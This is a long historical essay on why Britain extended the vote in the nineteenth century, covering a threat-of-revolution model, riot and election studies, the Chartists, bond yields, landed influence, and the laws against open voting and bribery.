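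If nothing changes, a poor person earns 0.50 a period. If a revolt preserved 56 per cent of the country's capital and the poor, who are 80 per cent of the population, divided it among themselves, each would get 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.70. Under democracy the poor would set the tax at 50 per cent. Each would keep 0.25 after tax and receive 0.50 from the common pool, for a total of 0.75. The poor therefore prefer revolt to the status quo but prefer democracy to revolt, so the elite can prevent a revolt by giving them the vote.

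It would rather prevent one more cheaply. The most it can offer while keeping power is 0.75 in threatening periods, with income falling back to 0.50 in quiet ones. An income of 0.75 in every period would be worth 7.5. From this the poor have to subtract the transfers of 0.25 that they will miss in future quiet periods. All future periods together are worth nine times a single one, and a share 1 − *q* of them will be quiet, so the elite's best offer is worth

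7.5 − 2.25 × (1 − *q*).

Revolt is worth 7.0 to the poor. If the threat of revolt recurs in one period out of ten, the elite's offer of transfers is worth about 5.5, and the poor would revolt. If it recurs in nine out of ten, the offer is worth about 7.3, and they would accept it. The two are worth the same when *q*, the share of periods in which the threat recurs, is about 0.78. By the 2000 paper's reasoning, the elite extends the vote if the threat recurs in fewer than about 78 per cent of periods, and otherwise pays transfers.

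The next table adds two variations.

| Case | Poor person's income: no change | After revolt | Under democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt preserves 56% of capital | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Revolt preserves 30% of capital | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Revolt preserves 30%, and the poor's own capital is worthless | 0 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

In the second case, revolt would leave the poor worse off than they are, so they don't attempt it, and the elite concedes neither votes nor money. Better repression would have much the same effect in the model, because those who revolt would suffer more.

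In the third case, revolt is just as destructive, but the poor are economically useless, for instance because machines now do their work. The country's total capital stays at 1, since the rich own the machines. Without a revolt the poor now earn nothing, so even the 0.375 they would get from one is worth fighting for, and the elite has to make concessions again.

In this model, the poor put pressure on rulers to reform only while they have the power to revolt. If the poor lose their economic value, that pressure increases because they have less to lose. Fear of revolution could therefore still lead to reform if rulers stopped needing people's work and taxes, but not if rulers had machines to do their policing and could safely ignore disruption.

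This doesn't make the first of these possibilities reassuring. The model's result depends on the assumption that poor people who lose their jobs are still just as able to overthrow the government, but much of their power to disrupt comes from being needed as workers and soldiers.

### The correction to the model

The figure of 78 per cent doesn't hold up. This result is part of a proposition that Acemoglu and Robinson corrected in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment by Dower, Finkel and colleagues.

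One problem with the calculation above is that it assumes the poor, if denied the vote today, expect to be denied it for ever. If the elite's policy is to extend the vote whenever revolt threatens, the poor should instead expect to get it at the next crisis. Transfers now and the vote later may be enough to keep them quiet, so the elite has a reason to delay. But it will have the same reason to delay at the next crisis, and the poor can foresee that too.

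Reworking the example with the 2000 paper's equations gives a much lower threshold. The elite is certain to extend the vote only if the threat recurs in fewer than about 26 per cent of periods. Between 26 and 78 per cent, no fixed policy works, because the elite withholds the vote if the poor expect to get it next time, and the poor revolt if they expect never to get it.

An equilibrium still exists in this range, but both sides act unpredictably. If the threat recurs in half of all periods, the elite extends the vote in about 28 per cent of crises and offers transfers in the rest, and the poor revolt after about 4 per cent of those offers. As threats become more frequent, the elite still shifts from extending the vote to offering transfers, but the change is gradual. Revolutions, which never happened in the original solution, now happen occasionally.

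Dower and colleagues treat democratization as a continuous choice, so rulers can concede a little or a lot. In the original model, rulers can only concede everything or nothing, which describes 1832 poorly.

### Who rioted and who got the vote

The farm labourers who burned the haystacks had no votes before 1832 and got none from the Act, which mostly enfranchised middle-class householders. It left more than 80 per cent of men without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson point out in a footnote that in their model a partial extension works as a commitment only if it gives the poor a majority of votes. They suggest that a version of the model with a middle class could explain gradual reform, but the two-player version can't explain why this Act would have calmed anyone threatening to revolt.

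Redistribution didn't come soon after the Act of 1832, either. They report that income inequality in England and Wales, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. The rise in taxes they cite starts from 1867. If the vote was a promise to share wealth, that promise fits the later Acts better than the Act of 1832. Within a few years of that Act, Parliament was also refusing the Chartists' demand for votes for all men.

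Unrest alone doesn't explain why reform came in 1832. Acemoglu and Robinson list earlier disturbances, including the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811–16 and the Peterloo Massacre of 1819. None of these led to parliamentary reform while the Tories were in office. By 1831 the government was run by people who had favoured limited reform for years, and fear of revolution may have helped them to pass it.

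Fear of revolution could also have given ministers a reason to separate the middle class from the poor. In November 1831, a letter writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, compared the bill to a deal made by a rich man who owed twenty men a sovereign each. The rich man paid the five strongest and cleverest in full and asked them to keep off the other fifteen. The five stood for the middle class and the fifteen for the workers. Grey had made a similar point more politely the month before, when he said reform should give governments "the support of the respectability, the wealth, and the intelligence of the country", as quoted in Brock's *The Great Reform Act (1832)*.

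This version of the argument fits the Act much better. Under it, the elite did not have to promise the poor anything and only had to win over people who might otherwise have led or organised them. The Whigs may have wanted middle-class voters for other reasons too, such as better policing. But the argument still depends on the threat of revolt, since the elite would not have needed to win over potential leaders if none of the people without the vote had been dangerous.

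### Riots and the election of 1831

All of this holds only if people with political power were afraid and fear changed what they did. Aidt and Franck tested this on the voters and patrons who chose the House of Commons in 1831. They mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. The average was 9.5, although 35 constituencies had none and the worst affected had 71. They then compared these counts with the share of seats that Whigs and Radicals won, allowing for each constituency's earlier election results, type of franchise, patronage, occupations and economic condition.

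Each additional riot near a constituency was associated with a Whig share of its seats 0.47 percentage points higher. Across England, the Whig share of seats in the average constituency rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831, and Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots.

Their own numbers suggest less. To get a half, they use the gap of 5.2 points between the quarter of constituencies with the most riots and the quarter with the fewest. But 5.2 points is only 38 per cent of a swing of 13.7. Multiplying 0.47 by the average number of riots gives about 4.5 points, or a third. (They also matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, and this method attributes about three quarters of the swing to the riots.)

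Aidt and Franck used a placebo test to check whether riots were simply more common in places that already leaned towards the Whigs. They looked at the 1830 election, which the riots couldn't have influenced much because they peaked after it. If Whig leanings explained the pattern, the areas with riots should have elected more Whigs in 1830 as well, but there was no statistically significant difference. Riots 50 to 75 km away also had no clear effect in 1831, as one would expect if voters reacted to violence they had seen themselves.

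The placebo test can't rule out other changes in the same places between the two elections. Aidt and Franck therefore predicted how many riots each constituency would have from the time it would take to walk there from Sevenoaks. Labourers seem to have copied disturbances they had seen or heard about from travellers, so the riots spread outwards from Sevenoaks along the main roads. The roads were there before the election, and if walking time was related to the result only because it affected the number of riots, this method isolates the effect of the riots.

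Using walking time from Sevenoaks to predict riots gives an effect of 2.53 points per riot, about five times the simple estimate of 0.47. An effect that large is hard to believe. At the average of 9.5 riots it comes to 24 points, so without the riots the Whigs would have lost by about ten points an election that they won comfortably. The margin of error is wide and only just includes the simple estimate. Constituencies near Sevenoaks were also near London, so the result may also reflect London's influence. Aidt and Franck adjust for each constituency's connections with London and other markets, but when they also add latitude and longitude, walking time becomes a weak predictor of riots.

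There is fairly good evidence that nearby riots helped the Whigs, but nobody knows how much. It is less clear that fear was the reason. A farmer who had watched his neighbour's barn burn may have voted for reform to prevent a revolution, or because he thought Parliament had neglected the countryside and needed new members.

### How MPs voted

In an early paper, Aidt and Franck found that political violence influenced voters in the 1831 election but not MPs, who responded instead to orderly meetings, demonstrations and petitions. Their later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), examined the 466 English MPs who voted on 22 March 1831 and found that violence in towns did have some influence on them, though violence in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than violence.

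Self-interest mattered too. The bill would take seats from boroughs in some counties and give seats to other counties, and MPs whose counties stood to gain were more likely to support it. Aidt and Franck calculate that the bill would have failed without these influences. But it passed by one vote, so two more votes against it would have defeated it, and even a small influence could have been decisive.

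Rural riots swayed voters but not their MPs, probably in part because most MPs did not live in the constituencies that elected them. Voters in market towns could smell the smoke from fires that their MPs read about in London.

The comparison is between MPs from violent counties and MPs from quiet ones, so it would also miss the effect of fear if news of Paris or Kent frightened the whole House equally. Peaceful protest is also hard to classify. The Commons received about 400 petitions about reform from the constituencies between September 1830 and the vote in March, compared with 20 in the previous two and a half years. Aidt and Franck treat petitions and meetings as information about what people wanted. But large, orderly meetings also showed that the reform movement could organise, which may have frightened some ministers more than a mob would.

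If MPs mainly wanted to satisfy public opinion, reform depended less on the danger of revolt than Acemoglu and Robinson suppose. But it would still have depended on MPs caring what people outside Parliament thought, and these studies cannot show whether MPs would have cared about a public that could not harm them.

### Evidence from investors, neighbours and newspapers

Lenders to the government seemed worried before the Act passed. Aidt and Franck summarise a study by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, which found that the yield on British government bonds, roughly the interest that investors demanded, rose in the run-up to the Act and fell immediately after it passed. This fits the idea that reform removed a danger of revolution, but investors may also just have been relieved that a two-year political crisis had ended.

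*Workers of the World, Unite!*, a 2014 paper by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, provides a wider test by studying franchise extensions in Europe between 1820 and 1938. It uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution, and finds that they made reform at home more likely. A British campaign for the vote could hardly have caused a revolution in Paris, and using events abroad also avoids the problem that unrest and reform in one country may have a common cause. But a revolution abroad may lead to reform by encouraging reformers as well as by frightening rulers. The result is also an average for many countries over more than a century, so it is little evidence of how much the events of July 1830 contributed to the Act of 1832.

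Elites may extend the vote to prevent unrest, and Marcucci, Rohner and Saia (2023), in *Ballot or Bullet*, tested whether the 1867 Act did so. They searched more than 300,000 newspaper articles for words such as "riot" and "disturbance", and recorded the months in which each of 184 English and Welsh boroughs had conflict during 1868 and 1869. Boroughs with many houses just below the old £10 threshold gained more voters than boroughs with few. The study used this difference, which probably had little to do with how restless a town was, to estimate the effect of the new votes.

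A study of the 1867 Reform Act found that the average increase in a borough's electorate, 89 per cent, reduced the chance of conflict in a given month by more than 12 percentage points, or about half. Conflict fell when the new voters could take part in the 1868 election, not when the Act became law. An elite that hoped to prevent unrest by extending the vote could therefore have been right, although this doesn't show that MPs passed the Act for that reason.

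The study fits less well with Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why votes bring peace. In their model, the vote keeps the poor quiet because it lets them tax the rich. Marcucci and colleagues found no increase in public spending over these two years, which was probably too short a time for one to appear. They think people became more peaceful because they had more political influence and because the local economy grew. Elections became more competitive, and the Commons received more petitions. If political influence was enough to calm people, extending the vote may have cost the rich less than the model implies, at least at first, because it did not yet raise their taxes.

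## Why Parliament could refuse the Chartists

Within six years of the 1832 Act, working people had built a mass movement to get the vote, larger than the reform movement of 1831–32. Parliament turned them down three times in ten years, and no revolution followed.

### The Charter and its petitions

The Chartists took their name from the People's Charter, which the London Working Men's Association, a society of skilled craftsmen, drew up in May 1838. Its secretary, William Lovett, was the main author. The Charter made six main demands:

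1. a vote for every man over 21
2. a secret ballot
3. constituencies of equal size
4. no property qualification for MPs
5. pay for MPs, so that working men could afford to sit in Parliament
6. a general election every year

Artisans such as handloom weavers, shoemakers and tailors were the core of the movement, according to *Chartism*, a survey essay. It was strongest in the manufacturing villages and small towns around the big industrial centres. Joseph Rayner Stephens, a Methodist preacher, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question" in 1838. Most Chartists thought workers would stay poor as long as a Parliament of property owners made the laws, so they would have seen no conflict between wanting votes and wanting bread, though historians used to argue about which they wanted.

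| Petition | Signatures | Commons vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 1.28 million | 235 to 46 against considering it |
| 1842 | 3.3 million | 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners |
| 1848 | 5.7 million claimed, 1.98 million counted | none |

The petitions differed a little. The first left out equal constituencies, and the second added two demands, one of them an end to the union with Ireland.

The 1848 count of the petition's signatures made the Chartists a laughing stock, because the clerks also found invented names and several signatures in Queen Victoria's name. But the official figure is doubtful too. Thirteen clerks took about seventeen hours, so each would have had to count two and a half signatures a second, and they must have estimated much of the total. Even their figure was more than twice the electorate that the 1832 Act had created.

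### Soldiers, railways and arrests

After the first refusal, some Chartists turned to force. On 4 November 1839 several thousand miners and ironworkers marched into Newport in South Wales, where about thirty soldiers in a hotel fired on them and killed more than twenty. A court sentenced the leaders to death, but the government transported them to Tasmania instead.

Parliament refused the Chartists a second time in May 1842, during a severe depression. That summer, wage cuts set off strikes by up to half a million workers. Strikers stopped the mills by pulling the plugs from their boilers, and many of their meetings resolved to stay out until the Charter became law. Sir Robert Peel's Conservative government sent in troops. At least ten people died, and the authorities arrested more than 1,500 in the north-west of England alone. The strikers prevented some of the wage cuts but did not win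 the vote.

Railways let a small army cover much more of the country. In *1848*, Saville (1987) quotes the army's Quartermaster-General, who told a committee in 1844 that a battalion of 1,000 men could get from London to Manchester in nine hours. The march would have taken 17 days. Town police forces had also grown since the 1830s, and by 1848 most large towns had enough constables to deal with ordinary disorder.

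Saville thinks the arrests did the lasting damage. A few national leaders drifted away, but the movement suffered more from losing its local organisers, most of whom never returned after prison. Chartism did not recover in South Wales after 1840 or in the Staffordshire pottery towns after 1842.

### Kennington Common, 10 April 1848

In February 1848 a revolution in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe in a few days. The Chartists had a third petition ready and planned to meet on Kennington Common, south of the Thames, and march with it to the House of Commons. Some of the speeches beforehand were bloodthirsty. Ernest Jones, one of the more militant leaders, told a crowd on 9 April that if the government arrested him, 100,000 Yorkshiremen would march on London.

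Ministers allowed the meeting but banned the procession. They put police on the bridges, hid soldiers in nearby houses, stables and government offices, and took over the national telegraph system for the week. The director of the British Museum asked for more protection, arguing that rebels could use the building as a fortress for ten thousand men.

According to Saville, the government had these forces in London that day:

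| Force | Number |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | 7,122 |
| Enrolled army pensioners | 1,231 |
| Professional police | just over 4,000 |
| Special constables | about 85,000 |

Special constables were civilians whom magistrates swore in to help the police for a short time. They had staves and armbands, and the Home Office always refused requests to give them guns.

The Chartists did not test any of this. Police saw groups of 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000 setting out peacefully from different parts of London. When Feargus O'Connor, the most popular Chartist leader, arrived, the police told him that the procession could not cross the river, and he asked the crowd to go home. Jones agreed, and complained that they had let themselves be caught on the wrong side of the bridges. A few men took the petition to Parliament.

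Chartism kept growing in the industrial north after this, although many textbooks treat it as the end of the movement. The growth lasted until the government made mass arrests late that summer. The police had arrested Jones in early June, and no Yorkshiremen marched on London.

### Who the special constables were

Most of the special constables came from the middle class, from wealthy merchants down to shopkeepers. In the London parish of Marylebone a retired general took command, and two rear admirals served under him. Aristocrats enrolled with all their menservants and had gamekeepers sent up from their estates. (The government did not take up an offer from the older boys of Rugby School.)

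Contemporaries also claimed that large numbers of working men had volunteered, which would mean that the Chartists did not speak for their own class. Saville is sceptical, because railway and gas companies enrolled their workers in bulk and a servant could hardly refuse his master. The coal-whippers, who unloaded coal ships on the Thames, received much praise for their loyalty, but one newspaper reported that their superintendent had more or less forced them to enrol. They later asked for their lost wages, and the government thought it wise to pay.

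Other workers refused. When a London magistrate went to swear in Lord Ellesmere's building workers, all but three refused the oath, though they promised to defend the building. In March the Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway had sworn in 700 of its men. The next day they held a mass meeting, complained that they had been given no time to think, and pledged not to resist anyone struggling to get working people represented in Parliament. Nobody knows how common this was, but the figure of 85,000 certainly overstates the number who were willing.

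### Why a larger movement won less

The usual explanation is that the middle class had changed sides. In 1831–32 ministers could not rely on prosperous townsmen for help against a crowd, but by 1848 they could. Many Chartists felt that the middle class had used working people to frighten Parliament in 1832 and then abandoned them.

Getting the vote cannot fully explain the change, because the change took too long. Middle-class householders had been voting for seven years when Thomas Attwood, the banker who had founded the Birmingham Political Union, presented the Chartists' first petition to the Commons in 1839. Saville also finds that parts of the middle class had hesitated in earlier crises and rallied completely only in 1848. By then Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws, the grain import taxes that manufacturers hated, and revolution in Paris had alarmed property owners. Clerks in lodgings,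 who had no vote until 1867, presumably enrolled alongside householders who could vote.

The French case suggests that the vote still mattered. Louis-Philippe's government had refused to widen a very narrow franchise, and when the crisis came, much of the National Guard, the citizen militia it relied on in Paris, would not defend it. Lord Normanby, the British ambassador, repeatedly told London that the king had fallen because he had lost his middle-class supporters. The comparison is imperfect because Britain's middle class was larger and richer than France's, but it suggests that the concession of 1832 made it easier to refuse the Chartists later.

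The Chartists also had very few supporters in Parliament. In 1831 the government had wanted reform. In 1848 Lord John Russell, who had introduced the first Reform Bill, was prime minister and directed the refusal. Peel's followers kept him in office. The Chartists were also asking for much more. The 1832 Act had left property owners in control of elections, whereas the Charter would have given working men most of the votes. This difference seems at least as important as the change in the middle class, since no faction of the elite stood to gain by giving way.

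Divisions among the Chartist leaders mattered less than textbooks suggest. *Chartism* notes that even Lovett, whose peaceful "moral force" Chartists are usually contrasted with a "physical force" wing, thought people had a right to arm themselves against a violent state. The Chartists' bigger weakness was that none of them had worked out what to do when Parliament refused their demands. Repression also caused some of the quarrelling, since members of a movement tend to blame each other when its organisers are imprisoned.

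Economic recovery helps explain why Chartism faded in the 1850s, but not why Parliament refused the Chartists' demands, because Parliament rejected the 1842 petition when the depression was at its worst.

Gareth Stedman Jones, a historian of Chartist ideas, gives more weight to concessions. He argues that Parliament's repeal of the Corn Laws and its factory reforms in the 1840s undermined the Chartists' claim that it would only ever legislate for the rich. Saville replies that the same state used force against the movement three times in ten years. The two views are compatible, since in Acemoglu and Robinson's model elites can use either material benefits or repression instead of extending the vote.

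### What bondholders thought of reform and repression

In *How Did Britain Democratize?*, Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015) used British government bond yields to measure how dangerous the reform and Chartist crises looked at the time. They preferred yields to speeches because politicians had reasons to exaggerate, while investors who misjudged the danger lost money.

The 3 per cent consol was a government bond that paid £3 a year for ever on a face value of £100. Its yield was the £3 divided by the market price, so the yield rose when nervous holders sold and the price fell. Around the 1832 Act, the price was about £92 in calm periods, a yield of about 3.25 per cent, and fell to about £77 in the crisis, which raised the yield to about 3.9 per cent.

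Dasgupta and Ziblatt examined monthly yields in the two years on either side of each Reform Act and of the Chartist failures of 1842 and 1848. To find out whether the changes in yields were unusual, they compared them with those in 1,000 periods of the same length drawn at random from 1825 to 1890.

| Episode | Rise from lowest to highest yield | Share of random periods with a smaller rise |
|---|---|---|
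| 1832 Act | 20.5% | 88% |
| 1842 Chartist failure | 15.7% | 70% |
| 1848 Chartist failure | 19.5% | 84% |
| 1867 Act | 9.6% | 57% |
| 1884 Act | 6.4% | 25% |

Yields rose before the 1867 Act, as they had before that of 1832, and fell back once reform was on its way, on average about ten months before it passed. In 1884 they barely moved. Around the Chartist crises they also rose and then fell, though Parliament had conceded nothing. Dasgupta and Ziblatt conclude that investors saw repression and reform as two ways of making the country safe. (The British crises were mild by European standards. Yields rose by 78 per cent in the Netherlands around 1848, and by 46 per cent in Germany.)

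Cox and Saiegh (2021), in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, dispute that consol prices measured fear of a British revolution. They argue that investors in 1830–32 were reacting to revolutions abroad and to the chance of a change of government at home. After allowing for foreign markets, they find nothing unusual in consol prices. They also note that revolutionaries would have threatened the great estates first, yet land rose in value by 2.8 per cent in 1830 and 1.8 per cent in 1831. Land changed hands so rarely that its price may have been slow to reflect fear, but their point about foreign markets is harder to answer.

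It applies more strongly to 1848, which Cox and Saiegh do not test. The four years around that crisis include a British banking panic in October 1847 as well as the revolution in Paris. For the three Acts, Dasgupta and Ziblatt also used daily or weekly prices to find the dates when yields shifted, and matched them to events such as the fall of Charles X in 1830. They did not do this for the Chartist years, so nobody knows how much of the rise in yields in 1848 was due to the Chartists, or how much of the fall was due to their defeat. But the bond prices give no sign that investors thought refusing the vote would make Britain a riskier borrower.

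### Force without volunteers

Repression was a real alternative to reform, and in 1848 the government used many civilians to carry it out. It may not have needed them to win. Saville finds that ministers never doubted they could defeat the Chartists, and 7,000 soldiers with cannon could have cleared Kennington Common.

Ministers needed the volunteers so that they could win without killing anyone. Governments remembered the Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and did not want to create martyrs in England, although they would accept far more deaths in Ireland. With tens of thousands of volunteers serving as special constables on the streets, ministers could keep the soldiers out of sight. The soldiers might also have been unreliable if ordered to fire. Police reported that one had promised to shoot over the Chartists' heads, and that three had stopped on Westminster Bridge to sign the petition. These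 were isolated cases and probably did not worry the army much.

A government with machines for policing would not have to ask any of these people for help. It could surround a crowd with overwhelming numbers and without bloodshed, whatever shopkeepers thought of the cause, and it would not need railwaymen to take an oath. It would also have less reason to keep the middle class on its side beforehand. In May 1832, when middle-class reformers supported the agitation, Wellington could probably not have raised nearly 85,000 special constables to hold London against reform. With machines he would not have needed them, and he could have tried to refuse the middle class's demands as Russell refused the Chartists' in 1848.

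For a time, fear of making martyrs might still restrain a government that could use machines to control crowds and replace soldiers. But martyrs worried Victorian ministers because they could draw larger crowds onto the streets and turn soldiers and voters against the government. A government with such machines would only have to worry about the voters, and the Chartists were demanding the vote because they did not have it.

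## How landowners kept power after 1832, and the laws against open voting and bribery

Acemoglu and Robinson show that, in their model, extending the vote always costs the elite more than occasional transfers would, and an elite accepts it only to avoid losing everything. In the earlier worked example, a rich person earns 3 units a period, and the 50 per cent tax that poor voters would set leaves him with 2, a third less, in every period from then on.

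British landowners lost far less than a third of their income after 1832, and they went on running the country for about fifty years. Perhaps Parliament passed reform because landowners had little to lose from it. If so, reform is weaker evidence that rulers share power only with people they need, because rulers need only a little pressure, or possibly none, to make a concession that does them little harm.

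### Cabinets, MPs and seats

The cabinet that introduced the first Reform Bill had thirteen members. Nine sat in the House of Lords, and the four in the Commons included an Irish viscount and the heir to an earldom. Gladstone's cabinet of 1880 had fourteen members, including six peers, the heir to a dukedom, and three men whose money came from the screw, cotton and wool industries. The aristocratic share of the cabinet had fallen only slowly, from eleven in thirteen to about half after two Reform Acts.

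Landed MPs are harder to count, because a banker could buy an estate and a squire could own a coal mine. Rosser (2009) lists 160 businessmen in the Parliament of 1852–57, about a quarter of the House. The rest included lawyers and army officers as well as landowners, and some of those lawyers and officers were landowners' younger sons.

Besley, Dann and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Peerage Effects*, matched about 10,500 MPs elected since 1831 with the family trees of the aristocracy. When MPs are counted once for each Parliament they sat in, about 23 per cent of Liberals and 23 per cent of Conservatives had a titled parent or grandparent, compared with under 2 per cent of Labour MPs. These figures somewhat understate how aristocratic the Conservatives were relative to the Liberals, because far more Conservatives sat in the later twentieth century, when aristocrats were rarer in politics.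 Even so, Victorian voters could not avoid aristocratic government just by voting Liberal.

Aristocratic birth helped men reach the cabinet mainly by getting them into the Commons young, which gave them more years of seniority. MPs with a titled parent or grandparent first entered at an average age of 36, compared with 44 for other MPs. These averages cover nearly two centuries, so the Victorian gap may have been different.

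Newcomers to Parliament struggled to establish political families. Van Coppenolle, in *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons*, compared MPs who narrowly won re-election after 1832 with those who narrowly lost, to see whether extra years in the House helped an MP's relatives enter it. The extra years made no difference, possibly because a few established families already dominated the Commons.

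The 1832 Act gave landowners more seats to contest. The English counties went from 80 MPs to 142, partly because Whig ministers wanted to balance the new industrial towns. Ministers also extended the boundaries of some small boroughs into the surrounding countryside, where landlords had more influence. Seventy-nine small towns kept their own MPs until 1885.

Ripon, a small Yorkshire borough, held a poll in 1832 for the first time in more than a century, as Rix (2020) notes in *Corruption at elections in Britain in the 19th century*. But many seats still went uncontested in later elections, leaving their voters with no choice. More than half of all MPs were elected unopposed in the general election of 1859, and about one in six in 1880.

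The Chandos amendment gave county votes to £50 tenants-at-will. According to The Peel Web, the cabinet did not want it, but some Radicals joined country gentlemen in supporting it because it added voters. Landowners probably gave up little by accepting these new voters, who were tenants whom they could evict.

Landlords did not control every county voter, and they had little influence over freeholders who lived elsewhere. Salmon points out that these freeholders could still vote in the county, and that many of them lived in London. Men also claimed county votes for owning church pews, burial plots and shares in gasworks, and an inquiry in 1846 found almost 600 kinds of qualifying freehold. Owners of small properties in towns often voted in the surrounding county.

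Landowners who lost in the Commons still had the House of Lords, where nearly every member held land and which could reject any bill until 1911. But the crisis of 1832 had shown that the peers could not safely use that veto against a government backed by the Commons, the king and much of the public.

### How a landlord knew how his tenant had voted

Until 1872 a voter had to announce his choice to the officials at the poll, often in front of the town hall or in the marketplace, while the parties' agents listened. A clerk wrote down his name, address and occupation next to his vote, according to *An Introduction to Special Issue* (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, 2016), a survey of research on the secret ballot. Printers published many of these records as poll books, in which a landlord or mill owner could look up how his tenants or workers had voted.

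Some landlords punished tenants for their votes. In 1829 the fourth Duke of Newcastle evicted tenants at Newark who had voted against his candidate, and when people complained, he asked whether he might not do what he liked with his own property. He became a leading symbol for the reform campaign, as Gaunt explains in *A Great Electioneer and His Motives Reconsidered*. He was not a typical patron, because he cared less than most about using his influence to gain office or income.

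Most landlords probably had no need to evict anyone. A tenant farmer who knew he could be evicted would be careful how he voted, and he often agreed with his landlord anyway, since both wanted a high price for grain. Historians therefore can't infer coercion just from a poll book in which all the tenants of an estate voted the same way.

Open voting had serious defenders, including the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill. He held that voters have a duty to consider the public interest, and so should vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". The argument works better if the people watching have no power over the voter. A tenant-at-will had to worry most about the scrutiny of his landlord, who could evict him.

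### Bribery and treating

Candidates who could not threaten voters could buy their votes. They gave voters cash, free food and drink (known as "treating"), or jobs that required no work.

A copy of the poll book for a Liverpool election of 1830 has notes in the margin showing what each voter received, a total of £19,602. ECPPEC adds that some of the men whom William Ewart had bribed voted for his opponent, so bribes did not always secure votes even when the candidate could check how men had voted.

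Bribery continued after the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867. In Gloucester, investigators found well over a third of the voters guilty of corrupt practices at the 1880 election, and one local councillor had personally handed out £1,382 in bribes. *Tackling the problem of electoral corruption* (Rix, 2024) describes Gloucester as among the worst of eight constituencies that royal commissions examined after that election. The commissions named 9,000 guilty people in total, including magistrates, mayors and merchants. Elsewhere, candidates hired messengers who, as one contemporary put it, "never carried messages except from one public-house to another".

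### The Ballot Act of 1872

Gloucester's voters were already voting in secret by then. Gladstone's Liberal government had got a ballot bill through the Commons in 1871, but the Lords rejected it. According to Spartacus Educational's *1872 Reform Act (Secret Ballot)*, when the bill came back in 1872, the government warned the peers that it would call a general election if they rejected it again, and they let it through.

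The Act replaced the spoken vote with a printed paper, which the voter marked out of sight, folded and put in a closed box. Secrecy was not complete, because each paper had a number that let a court match papers to voters if someone challenged the result, as Irish Legal News explains in *Irish Legal Heritage*. Men who could not read told the officials their choice aloud, often with party agents in the room, which left some of the poorest voters about as exposed as before.

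Landowners had reason to dislike the secret ballot. British MPs from areas with very unequal landholding were less willing to support it, according to research that Teorell and colleagues summarise. Nobody seems to have measured what the ballot cost British landlords. But when Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, right-wing parties lost votes and the price of land fell, apparently because buying an estate no longer meant buying its workers' votes.

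The political scientist Christopher Kam studied bribery in Britain using petitions from about 500 elections between 1820 and 1906. He finds that the secret ballot halved the price of a bribe, and he estimates that the price fell below wage levels. That makes sense, because a vote is worth less to a buyer who can't check it. Candidates then spent a larger share of their money on drink and on paying likely supporters to turn up. Their agents could still see whether a man went to the poll.

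The commissioners of 1880 reported that the ballot had not had "the slightest effect in checking bribery" and that it let many voters take money from both sides (quoted in PoliticsHome's *Secrets of the ballot box*). Their only hope was that bribers would get tired of wasting their money. Kam's evidence is compatible with their report, since it shows that the price of bribes halved, not that bribery stopped. But the commissioners looked only at places with a reputation for corruption, so Kam's evidence is a better guide to the country as a whole.

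*The Market for Votes in Victorian Britain* (2008), an unpublished paper, attributes the decline in corruption to earlier changes in the rules on election petitions, which judges had tried since 1868 in place of committees of MPs. It also finds that the growth of the electorate had nothing to do with the decline. The petition rules may well have mattered, but they can't have been enough, because courts and commissions still found corruption on a large scale in 1880, twelve years after the change.

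### Why MPs gave up open voting

Aidt and Jensen (2015) argue in *From Open to Secret Ballot* that economic growth had already made votes too expensive to buy. In their model, a voter's price is the sum that would compensate him for living under the party he likes less. A richer man wants a larger sum because an extra pound matters less to him. If a voter minds the wrong party winning as much as losing 2 per cent of his income, he sells his vote for £1 when he earns £50 a year and for £1 10s. when he earns £75. A calculating voter might sell for much less, since his one vote almost certainly won't decide who governs. Growth also gives people other jobs to go to, which makes threats less effective. Once buying votes costs more and achieves less, politicians who depended on it stop fighting to keep it.

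They tested this on fourteen countries between 1820 and 1913. Countries were more likely to adopt the secret ballot as they got richer. With everything else at its average, the chance of adoption in a given year was 0.3 per cent, and a large rise in income per head (one standard deviation) raised it to 2.6 per cent. The size of the electorate did not help to predict adoption once they allowed for income. Income did not predict when countries extended the vote, so any effect growth had on the secret ballot does not seem to have extended to the franchise.

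Their British test is much weaker. If voters had been turning out for the money, turnout should have dropped after 1872, and dropped most in less developed places, where more votes were for sale. Aidt and Jensen compared the elections of 1868 and 1874 in 65 constituencies, using the number of people per house to measure how urban each was. The results are in the predicted direction but only borderline significant. People per house could equally reflect poverty, and the sample includes only constituencies with one seat.

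The ballot had other causes too, including a Liberal government that wanted it. But the economic argument explains why the old system had fewer supporters by 1872 than in 1832.

### The Act of 1883

At the 1880 general election, candidates declared spending of £1,737,300, about £750,000 more than in 1874. Actual spending was probably between £2 million and £3 million. Candidates at Sandwich spent £2,000 on flags and banners, mainly to pass money to voters. Courts unseated eighteen MPs for corruption, and four more after by-elections. Fourteen of the twenty-two were Liberals and eight were Conservatives.

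Neither party could blame the other, and no one liked spending so much on elections. A candidate who cut his spending alone would annoy his supporters and might lose, whereas a legal limit would bind his opponent too. MPs also expected the vote to be widened in the counties soon, which would add many voters and make campaigns much more expensive. So when Sir Henry James, the Liberal attorney general, introduced a bill in January 1881 to limit spending, the Conservative leaders supported it.

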